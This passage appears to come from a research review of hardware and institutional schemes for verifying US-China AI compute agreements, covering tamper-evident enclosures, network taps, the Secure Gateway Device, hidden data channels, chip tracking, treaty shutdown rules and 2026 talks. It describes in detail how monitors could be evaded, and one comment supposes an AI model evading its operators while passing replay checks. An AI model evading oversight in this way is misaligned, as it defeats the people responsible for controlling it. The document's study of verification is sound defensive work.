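Banks already use sealed security modules, but AI chips produce far more heat, up to 1,200 watts for NVIDIA's B200. To cool the chip, air could flow through a metal foam that leaves no straight path for a tampering tool, or liquid could circulate inside the enclosure and pass its heat through the wall.

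Repairs are another problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run suffered 466 interruptions in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to hardware faults. An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to install than one around each chip, but it is more likely to need opening. The owner could include spare chips and leave broken ones in place. Otherwise, inspectors from the other side would have to attend the repairs, and each one would be an opportunity to tamper.

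### Sharing the enclosure between rivals

An audit can't determine how strong a casing is, so Aarne and Petrie consider three ways for states that distrust each other to build one.

Joint design would make a weakness in the enclosure harder to hide, as it would in a processor. But Petrie and Aarne warn that a participating state might still steer the design towards an enclosure vulnerable to a laser attack that only that state knew about.

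Each state could instead build its own enclosure, with one inside the other. Suppose the chips are in state P's data centre and state V wants to protect the module from P. P knows how to open its own enclosure, so V relies entirely on the one V built. P might suspect that V's enclosure contains a hidden transmitter, so it would want its own on the outside to block radio signals. The disadvantages are extra cost, a second layer that heat must cross, and repairs that require both states to open their enclosures.

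In the third arrangement, each bloc builds the enclosures for the other's chips and has every reason to make them as strong as it can. This arrangement doesn't need a second layer.

Having rivals build each other's enclosures works best when the enclosures only record tampering. If V built enclosures that could destroy P's chips, V could hide a timer in them to destroy the chips during a crisis. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping the builder away from the installed chips so that it can't exploit a backdoor, but this wouldn't stop a timer, which needs no outside signal. Nested enclosures carry the same risk if V's layer can destroy the chip. Rivals could avoid this risk by agreeing that no enclosure will do more than erase keys, but they would then have no automatic enforcement.

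The two states can't build guarantee processors for each other. An enclosure has to keep people out, but the processor has to read P's data, report on it truthfully and perhaps decide whether P's chips may run. Aarne and Petrie warn that if V built it, V could plant a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict P's chips. If P built the processor for its own chips, V would have no reason to believe the reports. The two states would have to audit one design together, or fit a processor from each side and compare the outputs.

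### A checking centre on neutral ground

Harack and colleagues would keep the hardware in the prover's data centre simpler and do the complicated checking elsewhere. One version of their scheme relies on the AI chips' sealed mode. The other, which suits states that distrust the chip vendor, uses new hardware on the network:

1. Both states inspect P's data centre, including its cables, and leave seals and sensors to detect later changes.
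2. While P's chips work, the network hardware makes commitments to the data passing through it and sends them to V. P keeps the data.
3. P later sends the data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both states have inspected and guard together.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitments, then run V's tests on them. V can keep the contents of its tests secret, so P can't prepare for them.
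5. Both states learn the result, and the computers erase the data.

The hardware in P's data centre only has to keep accurate records, not judge whether the work was legal. Harack and colleagues suggest that if the states can't agree on one network device, each could install its own. Both devices would have to produce the same commitments, but only P's would store the data.

Harack and colleagues think states might design, build and deploy such narrow-purpose hardware after as little as several months of focused work, and verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years. They acknowledge many unanswered questions about the cost and time needed at scale. Several months seems plausible for building a prototype but much too short for two rival governments to accept one.

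The neutral centre would still need powerful processors. Harack and colleagues propose using confidential computing there, which NVIDIA's H100 already offers, so the states would again depend on a vendor's root of trust. The danger is smaller than in P's own data centre, because the building can be isolated, both sides can guard it, and little more than a pass or fail has to leave it. A backdoor would have trouble leaking P's model from there, but it could still turn a fail into a pass. To guard against this, the states could run the most important tests on chips from both countries.

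The centre would also attract spies, since it would receive P's models and V's secret tests. According to Harack and colleagues, experts do not believe that any civilian AI data centre can withstand a serious attack by a capable state. Each side might therefore reserve the right to erase or destroy the centre's computers if the other tried to seize them. Doing so would stop the checks but leave P's own chips running, so this right is less dangerous than an off switch inside those chips.

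Some violations could escape the centre's tests. P might hide data in the last digits of numbers or in timestamps, where it would look like noise. AI systems that use the internet are also hard to check, because they can exchange information with computers outside the scheme. If the automated tests gave an unclear result, human assessors could examine the data at the centre and send out a single bit for each judgement. They might have to accept limits on their work or travel for years afterwards, because they would remember what they had seen.

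### Would the enclosure keep a state out?

The American FIPS 140 standard rates the physical protection of security modules from 1 to 4. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices on sale, made by IBM and a company called Private Machines, had the highest rating. Nobody had publicly broken them, but the makers reveal little about how they work. Strong physical protection also doesn't make up for a mistake in the processor it encloses. In 2001, researchers at the University of Cambridge extracted keys from an older IBM module through a software flaw, without opening the enclosure.

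Petrie and Aarne believe that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but find the cost per device hard to estimate. A high cost would deter a state from tampering with thousands of devices, but not from opening one to steal a model.

Aarne and Petrie would therefore keep a register of all the devices and send inspectors to check a random selection. Baker and colleagues likewise consider random inspections necessary unless the hardware is tamper-proof. Inspectors can examine an enclosure without destroying the chip, so they can check far more devices than an audit that takes chips apart. If they checked a random 5 per cent every three months, the chance of reaching one particular device within two years would be

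1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34 per cent

Inspectors would almost certainly check at least one of 1,000 altered devices in the first round, but they would detect the tampering only if it left a mark they recognised. Researchers have defeated many kinds of tamper-evident seal. The operator could also claim that the altered devices had broken or gone missing. Aarne and Petrie suggest that devices log when they were switched off, and that a trusted facility destroy the ones that fail.

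These measures make a tamper-evident module more credible than one that has to enforce rules without inspectors. A state that secretly opens thousands of enclosures runs a high risk of discovery, but once a state has openly left the agreement, it no longer fears inspectors and can assign thousands of specialists to opening the enclosures it holds.

### Prototypes in late 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned the three flexHEG reports of 2025. By then, a prototype could monitor an AI chip by measuring its power use in detail. This is much less than the full design, since power readings can't show exactly what a chip computed. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, but the projects Amodo described in the second half of 2026, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, were still pilots and test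 sites.

Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building a pilot on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. The pilot copies network traffic and repeats some of the calculations to check them. The company is also working on power analysis and on ways to hash network data and wipe memory.

Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods. The attackers control the test plan and publish the results, including the failures. This is a better test than a demonstration by the builders, because an enclosure or module that works perfectly in a demonstration may still fail against a competent attacker.

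Amodo gives no test results or budgets for either project. It reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. American funding could speed up the engineering, but China would have little more reason to trust the module than an NVIDIA chip if only American and allied engineers had built and attacked it.

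## Can verification work without any processor that both sides trust?

Both the guarantee processor and the neutral checking centre need at least one processor that the two states have to audit or duplicate. In 2026 Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, proposed that researchers largely stop trying to make general-purpose processors or AI chips that two rival states could both trust. Each state would instead use its own chips to check the other's.

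The main reason to do without a trusted processor is that nobody can prove a chip has no hidden functions. Cankaya cites Trojans that alter only a chip's doping, and points out that even a simple device for copying network traffic needs a complicated signal processor to turn light into bits. Securing the supply of such parts for a single country's security agencies already takes years. Nuclear laboratories spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust but, by Cankaya's account, failed with anything beyond extremely minimal chips. Cankaya also wants a system that states could add to their existing AI chips within weeks or months, which leaves no time to design and audit a new processor.

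A reader commenting on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute*, the version of the paper posted on the forum LessWrong, objected that analysing a chip's random numbers would expose the doping attack. This is doubtful, because the altered generator that Becker and colleagues described in 2013 still passed standard tests. Cankaya's argument is weaker for small, slow chips, since inspectors have found every planted change in a 40 nm chip, but much stronger for processors fast enough to handle a data centre's traffic.

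### Glass instead of silicon

Data centres send much of their data as light through glass fibres. This light is easy to copy with a passive optical splitter, which divides one beam between two fibres. The simplest kind is two strands of glass fused together, with no transistors or firmware, so an inspector can check it with a microscope. If a device built by state V sends its output through a splitter, state P receives the same signal as V and can see whether it contains anything extra. Cankaya calls this "watching the watchers" in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*.

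V's device could still hide a message in the exact timing or wavelength of the light, which P's copy might not register. P therefore puts its own transmitter in the path. The transmitter turns the light into electrical signals and resends the same bits as new light, at times that P chooses. V must then check that P has not changed the bits, so a second splitter returns a copy of the outgoing signal to V's device.

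Some links also have to be data diodes, which carry data in only one direction. Engineers can build one from a sender with a laser but no light sensor and a receiver with a light sensor but no laser. P can attach splitters to the link and check for any signal going backwards.

### One request, from question to verdict

Suppose a customer sends a question to an AI model in P's data centre.

1. The question enters the building through a cable fitted with V's network tap, and the answer leaves the same way.
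2. The tap hashes the traffic in fixed groups of packets, the small units in which networks carry data. It doesn't detect where one answer ends and the next begins, because that would take a more complicated device with more weaknesses.
3. The hash leaves through P's transmitter and the splitters. P recomputes it from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.
4. V stores the hash. P stores the data and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which job.
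5. Perhaps months later, V selects this hash at random and sends a challenge through a data diode into a sealed audit room in P's building.
6. P supplies the original traffic, the model and the details needed to repeat the calculation.
7. Computers from P, V and preferably a third party each check the data against the hash, run the model again and compare the job with the agreed rules.
8. If the computers all reach the same verdict, it leaves through another splitter, so that both states see it.

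The hash is a commitment, so P can't replace the data with something more innocuous after receiving the challenge. If P can't produce data that match the hash, it fails the check. If the repeated calculation gives a different answer, or the computers' results differ from each other, the states have to investigate.

P's confidential data never leave the building, even in encrypted form, whereas Harack and colleagues would send them to a neutral centre. The disadvantage is that P has to let V's programmable computers handle its models, and even a few leaked bits could matter. Cankaya expects the audit room could be as small as three server racks, which would make it practical to guard very closely.

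V may not have any fast AI chips that it trusts. In Cankaya's design, a small trusted device can use an untrusted chip for the heavy computation. The device gives the chip the inputs but not the answer P claims to have produced, so a compromised chip can't simply repeat it. The device then compares the two answers itself. But the customer's question could contain a hidden copy of P's answer, and a chip made by P's firms could have a backdoor that looks for it. V would be safer with chips from another country, and it could repeat a few calculations slowly on its own processors.

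Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the audit room. P would prove that a particular model had produced an answer, without V's computers ever touching P's data. With a method called zkLLM, one A100 chip takes about 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips out of a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, V could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the requests broke the rules. However, these proofs work with whole numbers and do not yet reproduce the way AI chips round their results.

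### The Secure Gateway Device

Hashing the traffic does not stop P from hiding messages in it. Every packet has a header with delivery information, and the sender can choose some of it freely. For example, a customer's computer picks a port number for each connection. An accomplice could send one secret bit per request by choosing port 5000 or 5001, which adds up to about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 requests a second. P's own servers could send nearly 15 bits each time they opened a connection to the outside.

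*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a Secure Gateway Device designed to remove these choices. The device sits where the data centre connects to the outside world and does three jobs.

The first is header scrubbing, in which a component called a warden overwrites every field that could hide a message. The warden can set padding to zero, but port numbers and some other fields have to be unpredictable, because an outsider who could guess them might hijack a connection. P and V jointly generate random values for these fields in advance, using a coin-flip protocol, and the warden uses them in a fixed order. It also keeps a table of the original port numbers so that replies reach the right place.

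The warden then holds the packets for about 10 milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule, so the gaps between them can't carry a message. Finally, a separate processor hashes the packets' contents and sends the hashes to V.

| Component | Who relies on it | How the other side checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip devices | Each state relies on its own | Each number must match an earlier commitment |
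| Warden | Neither | Both watch its output through splitters and compare it with the joint random numbers |
| Hash processor | V | P recomputes every hash |
| Transmitter that retimes the hashes | P | V compares what it sent with what came out |
| Splitters and optical isolators | Both | Both inspect them |

The coin flips could give V an off switch. If V's device stopped taking part, the warden would run out of joint random numbers, and P's data centre could no longer open connections in the agreed way. The states could avoid this by letting P use its own random numbers while V's device is out and marking that traffic as unverified.

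V has to check only a small sample of the hashes. As with Cankaya's replay checks, 3,200 random challenges are enough to detect 0.1 per cent misreporting with 96 per cent confidence, however much traffic there is.

P needs much more storage than V. Cankaya and colleagues consider a data centre with 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with every token sent in its own 200-byte message. A year of this traffic would fill about 1,260 petabytes. If each message were hashed separately, V would have to store 200 petabytes of hashes. At €500 for a 28-terabyte drive, P's disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre. Putting more tokens in each message and more messages under each hash would greatly reduce both storage totals.

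Larger groups also protect P's secrets. A model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens, so if each hash covered one token in a standard message, V could hash every possibility and look up the token. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a specialised chip could guess a meaningful sequence of up to about seven tokens within a month. They suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing many packets together.

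### What could still get out

The gateway can't scrub the AI model's answers without changing what customers receive, so P can still hide messages in any differences that V tolerates on replay. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the worst cases for three hidden channels:

| Hidden channel | Capacity | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to answers from 200,000 chips | 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days | Exact replay |
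| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond period on one link | About 19 bits per period | Fix the number for each connection |
| Faked hardware failures that cut answers short | About 1,000 bits a day | Look for unusual failure rates, or add random interruptions |

A thousand bits a day is far too little to steal a model, but it is enough for a short message, such as the conclusion of a secret research project. The gateway also does little about messages hidden in customers' requests. P could therefore give its chips forbidden work through ordinary-looking requests, and the gateway would limit only how much of the result could leave.

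V needs other ways to detect the hidden work itself. Cankaya suggests a memory challenge, in which V fills a machine's memory with random data and then asks for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. If P has kept something else in that memory, it has to fetch the missing piece from another machine, which takes one or two microseconds instead of the roughly tenth of a microsecond needed to read local memory. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can reliably use this delay to tell one server's memory from another's.

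### What inspectors still have to check

Inspectors would guard the data centre instead of examining transistors. Cankaya's list for continuous monitoring includes everyone who enters and the devices they touch, the cables to V's taps and sensors, the outer perimeter, and any suspicious radio signals or sounds from the servers. Inspectors would also check random samples of the splitters, diodes and sensors, and confirm which state had made each computer. The optical parts should be easy to swap, so that either side can take one to a laboratory without warning.

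The scheme fails if P has another way to get data out of the building, such as a hidden radio or a signal in the power lines. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep such leaks below a few thousand bits a second, but not to eliminate them. Shielding and jamming would help. The best power-line filters are specialised products assembled and tested largely by hand, so someone would have to develop a version for mass production.

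Each state also needs chips that it trusts. Cankaya argues that a state should distrust any chip made or assembled abroad, even after inspecting it. The United States and China could probably meet this standard for simple devices, but most countries could not. States could partly address this problem by using field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), general-purpose chips whose circuits the buyer configures after delivery. A useful backdoor is harder to plant in a chip without knowing what circuit it will contain.

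### Exact replay

One commenter on LessWrong argued that exact replay was a much bigger demand than Cankaya had implied. A single unpredictable software component would break it, much of the software is closed, and any update could change the results. Developers would have to freeze their tools or keep retesting them, and would have a strong incentive to move serious work to unmonitored chips.

Cankaya replied that modern software for running models already gives repeatable results if the conditions stay the same. Cankaya's tests support this. Models from Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and others, run with unmodified software, gave identical results each time, except for some models whose weights had been compressed to integers, because the software for those added numbers in whatever order they arrived. The commenter accepted the point for running models but not for training them.

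Training is harder to verify because each step depends on the one before. *If you can't trust then verify*, a simplified account of the design that Cankaya reviewed in draft, notes that checking one training result could mean taking over the entire data centre to rerun the work since the last saved copy of the model. It suggests training methods in which groups of chips work separately and exchange results only occasionally, so that auditors could repeat one group's share. Cankaya would start by verifying how models are run, and would rely on audits of finished models until better checks for training are ready.

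Training across several data centres is also harder to verify because huge amounts of data pass between them. Another commenter suggested requiring every hash that leaves one monitored site to match a hash arriving at the next. Cankaya thought this much traffic would be expensive to capture in full and proposed sampling the links at random, without P knowing which link V was watching.

### Errors, excuses and hidden sites

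A mismatch alone doesn't show whether the cause is cheating, faulty hardware or a mistake in the checking software. V's computer in the audit room could also leak data through deliberate faults. If the states tolerated ten faults a day and each leaked one bit, V could extract about 3,650 bits a year, enough for 14 encryption keys of 256 bits.

Two commenters thought false alarms could undermine the whole system. Cankaya would use AI programs, called inspector agents, to judge whether a job had a forbidden purpose, and they would sometimes be wrong. If they checked 3,200 jobs a day, of which 0.1 per cent were violations, and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the innocent ones, investigators would receive about 32 false alarms a day and at most three or four real cases. A cheat could keep the number of alarms at its usual level until V got used to ignoring them. This weakens the covert-adversary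 argument that even a modest chance of detection can deter cheating, because detection deters only if it leads to blame.

Cankaya recognises the problem and calls for tests to identify typical false alarms, and for a procedure, agreed in advance, in which P discloses more and more until the states can attribute the mismatch to error or malice. The paper leaves the details to politics. One commenter objected that no procedure can separate cheating from error better than the evidence allows, which seems right for rules that need judgement. But the question of whether a model is on an approved list has a definite answer, so an agreement could start with rules like that.

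Another commenter pointed out that fear of being caught might not deter an AI model that was trying to evade its operators. The model's traffic would pass the replay check, because it would come from the declared model.

The largest gap is that V can monitor only the data centres it knows about. A commenter argued that the two states would at least need a chip-tracking method that both trusted, since a government and its companies could secretly build another site. Cankaya agreed that this was a very important problem but treated it as outside the design and expected the solutions to be more political than technical.

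### How much of this exists

The Secure Gateway Device is still only a design. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 million bits a second, while a single data-centre link typically carries 100 billion. They say the design still needs real-world validation, and they estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, with parts costing less than the engineers' time.

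Most of the parts are already in use elsewhere. Frankfurt's stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, and researchers at Rice University have built a warden from a reprogrammed network switch that keeps up with a 100-gigabit link. But the Rice warden works only if everyone trusts its owner, and Cankaya says nobody has yet built a warden directly into an FPGA's circuits.

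Amodo has compared types of network tap and run early experiments on wiping memory. Its H200 pilot comes closest to testing the wider system. The pilot can show whether the parts work together at realistic speeds, but testing the central claim would require two parties to supply their own devices and try to defeat each other's.

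## Which international AI arrangements can work without a shared hardware anchor?

Cankaya's scheme is meant to check what a data centre computes, request by request. Many agreements would need much less checking, and some would need none.

| Arrangement | What each side has to confirm | Evidence that works without trusted chips | Where it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident hotline | That a message really comes from the other government | Encryption equipment that each side controls | Nobody can make a government send a warning |
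| Shared safety practices | That developers test their models | Documents, visits, independent tests of released models | Models that a state never releases |
| Chip counts and data-centre declarations | How many chips exist and where they are | Inspectors, seals, factory records, satellite images | Chips with no known owner, small or hidden sites |
| Limits on large training runs | How much computing goes into one model | Power meters, slow connections between groups of chips, switching chips off | Low limits, which a few hidden chips could break |
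| Rules on what a model is used for | The content and purpose of the work | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Almost at once, because permitted and forbidden uses look alike from outside |

### Hotlines and safety tests

Rival governments could share a hotline for AI incidents without trusting each other's equipment, much as Washington and Moscow did with the hotline they set up in 1963. They encrypted it with commercially available Norwegian machines. Each side made the random key tapes for its own messages and delivered copies through its embassy, so neither had to reveal anything about its secret ciphers.

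Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, warns that a government could mistake a faulty AI system, or a cyber operation that an AI started on its own, for a deliberate attack, and might have little time to check. Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, would start with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. But in both countries most of the expertise is in companies and universities, so the official who answers may not understand the warning.

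Safety tests also don't require trusted chips if the developer publishes the model's weights, as many Chinese companies do. The other government can then download the model and test it on its own computers. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes that a neutral body set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and that authorised auditors test models against them. The United States could bar websites and cloud companies from hosting foreign open models that have not passed.

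A closed model is harder to check because its developer could submit one version for testing and run another. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks confidential computing is probably good enough to start with. In a demonstration, the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected the test code together and ran it without revealing their private data to each other. But Harack would not count on today's confidential computing to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

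### Six layers of evidence

Verifying limits on computing requires evidence from inside the rival's territory. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that declared models and their outputs were produced as claimed, that they have the required properties, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist. Each of their six layers of evidence is meant to cover all four tasks, so that the others still work if one fails.

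| Layer | Main limit | Does it need a processor both sides trust? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing | Yes |
| Network taps | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips | Usually, though Cankaya's design tries to avoid it |
| Power meters and other sensors | Someone has to repeat samples of the work to check what it was | Not for the meters, but usually for the repeated work |
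| Whistleblower programmes | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | No |
| Interviews with staff | Depends on how well people lie | No |
| National intelligence | Other countries can't easily check the findings | No |

The three layers that rely on people need the least preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to evade the other three until researchers solve a long list of problems.

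How well a whistleblower programme works depends heavily on the size of the secret. If each of n people has an independent chance r of reporting a violation within a year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If each person on a secret project independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent for a project of 200 people but only 18 per cent for a project of 20. A government would also choose loyal staff and threaten them, which lowers each person's chance of exposing the project. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so a secret project may need fewer people, and inspectors would have fewer people to interview.

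Interviewers can question staff separately and look for inconsistencies. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's permission, but a state that discovers a violation through a spy may be unable to prove it publicly without exposing the spy.

### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten split enforcement into three problems: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

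New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging, three firms make the high-speed memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Monitoring factories has a precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American inspectors checked what left a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. But chips are much easier to smuggle than missiles, and monitoring TSMC would not help with chips that China makes at home.

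Existing chips are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, but it has located only 15 per cent of them in specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for ten hidden sites with 100,000 chips each.

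Satellites can find large data centres because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts but can fit in a building of 2,000 square metres. Rows of cooling towers beside a building that size would look odd, since only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. In one test, an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that level.

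Electricity records can reveal a site that draws steady power day and night, if the local utility cooperates. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw steady power, and a state could disguise a data centre as a mine. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some using as much as 500 megawatts.

Whether a hidden site matters depends on the limit the states have agreed on. The times below assume each H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, roughly half its peak speed for 8-bit numbers.

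| Hidden H100s | What an outsider might see | Time to do 10²⁴ operations | Time to do 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 4 months | Over 300 years |
| 1,000 | Coolers like those on a hospital | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers, unless the state hides them | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | A site that is difficult to hide | 3 hours | 4 months |

Published proposals for a ban on large training runs include both limits. Satellites and intelligence could do much to support the higher limit, although Koopmanschap and Barten caution that nobody can rule out even a site with 100,000 chips if a state works hard to conceal it. These methods cannot support the lower limit.

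Any fixed limit also becomes less useful over time. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability each year to about a third of the previous year's amount. At that rate, work that takes 10,000 chips today would need about 41 five years from now.

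### Limiting what known data centres do

If 10,000 chips are supposed to be idle or running declared jobs, about 100 of them could do other work without being detected by a power meter accurate to 1 per cent. An operator could also declare an inefficient job, run an efficient version, and use the saved power for secret work. To catch this, inspectors would need to know how much power the most efficient version of each job would use, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem.

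Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that a state could also make the power readings of a training run look like other work, though this would be harder if verifiers had temporary access to its code. They see more promise in limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. Training one model across many groups requires exchanging large sets of updates to its weights, while running a finished model produces text, which takes up very little space.

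If each group has 128 chips, and each chip produces 2,000 four-byte tokens a second, a connection of about one megabyte a second can carry all of a group's text. If the groups were jointly training a model with 70 billion parameters and exchanged a two-byte correction for each parameter, one exchange would be 140 gigabytes and take about 39 hours over that connection. Training normally needs many thousands of exchanges.

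Inspectors could enforce this limit by checking the cables, without seeing any code or trusting any AI chip. But developers are getting better at training with fewer and smaller exchanges of data between groups of chips, and nothing prevents a single group from training a model on its own. A group of 128 H100s could do 10²⁴ operations in about three months but would need about 250 years for 10²⁷, so this method, too, suits a high limit on training compute much better than a low one.

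### A treaty that switches chips off

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Cankaya also works, published a draft treaty with a very low limit in November 2025. Scher and colleagues, who wrote it, believe that AI much more capable than humans could cause human extinction. They want to halt its development, possibly for decades, until it can proceed safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement through a joint council.

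The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times as many operations as the ban allows. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. The draft sets this threshold so low because 16 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ limit in about two years.

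Scher and colleagues would at first rely on inspectors with continuous physical access to the chips, rather than on attestation. They argue that if nobody knew where the chips were, their owners could get round attestation, for example by refusing firmware updates. Where inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, Article VII would require the operator to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

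Confirming that a chip is off is far easier than finding out what a running chip computes. It would take only a power meter, a sealed switch and a camera, none of which needs a modern processor. A treaty that requires states to switch off chips could therefore begin without trusted hardware. Better hardware could come later and let more chips run with fewer inspections, which would reduce how much computing the states have to give up.

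Applying the rule today would probably require most of the world's AI computing to stop, or run under close supervision, until inspectors were satisfied. The verifier could also keep a rival's chips off by saying that it is not convinced. The prover at least keeps the switch in its own building and can leave the agreement, whereas it might have no way to undo a shutdown hidden inside a chip. But that control would also let a state restart its data centres quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger and rely on other countries to respond in time.

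Koopmanschap and Barten consider inspectors, sensors and shutdown technically sufficient to control the chips in monitored facilities, but they do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

The draft also restricts research into better AI methods, which may not show up in power readings. Scher and colleagues would check for this research through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, since they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it.

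### Deterrence instead of inspection

Some strategists would rely on threats of sabotage instead of inspections. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that if one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project by cyberattack or, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. Each state would know this and hold back from seeking dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare this to nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate.

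This approach needs no shared hardware and no foreign inspectors, but a state still has to know what its rival is doing. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival has a forbidden project. Intelligence agencies would detect a real one 90 per cent of the time, and would wrongly report one 5 per cent of the time when none existed. The chance that a report is correct is then

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045) ≈ 67 per cent

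so a third of attacks would hit a country that had kept its word. The threat also gives every state a reason to bury its data centres or split them up, which makes the intelligence worse. Deterrence could work against a very large and visible project. It is a weak substitute for verification when a dangerous project could fit in an ordinary building.

States can also hold back voluntarily as long as their rivals do. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced the withdrawal of thousands of short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty or inspections. Both governments wanted to be rid of many of these weapons anyway, and each kept enough others to deter an attack. But the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which also had no inspections. Unverified restraint is therefore most plausible for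 AI where cheating would gain a state little, as with warnings about accidents or controls on terrorists' access to models. It is less plausible for a promise to stop training the most powerful models, because a state could gain a lot by cheating.

### What governments agreed in 2026

According to Fudan University, China and the United States agreed in November 2023 to begin official talks on AI and held the first round in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw them largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, while Washington treated them as a specialised channel for managing risks. The talks then lapsed for two years.

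In Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived their governments' talks on AI, though only China said so in its official account. The White House's list of outcomes, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to hold the talks.

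China and the United States held the first of these talks in September, as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they formally established a dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The announcements commit both sides to exchanging views and creating the channel, but not to any limit on AI.

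On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

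After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This rule governs how AI is used, and even a perfectly trusted chip could not verify compliance. The chip might prove that someone had pressed a button, but not that they had thought about the decision or had time to refuse.

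Nothing the two governments have announced depends on shared hardware, and neither do Xiao's proposals. They begin with preventing misuse by terrorists and criminals, then add a joint technical working group on testing and incident reports. Xiao considers the main obstacles political and suggests that governments avoid new sanctions just before a meeting. Xiao criticises Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda, which has left Washington to shape much of the discussion.

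According to Asia Times (2026), some other Chinese commentators are more suspicious and argue that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI. Fudan University (2026), by contrast, calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

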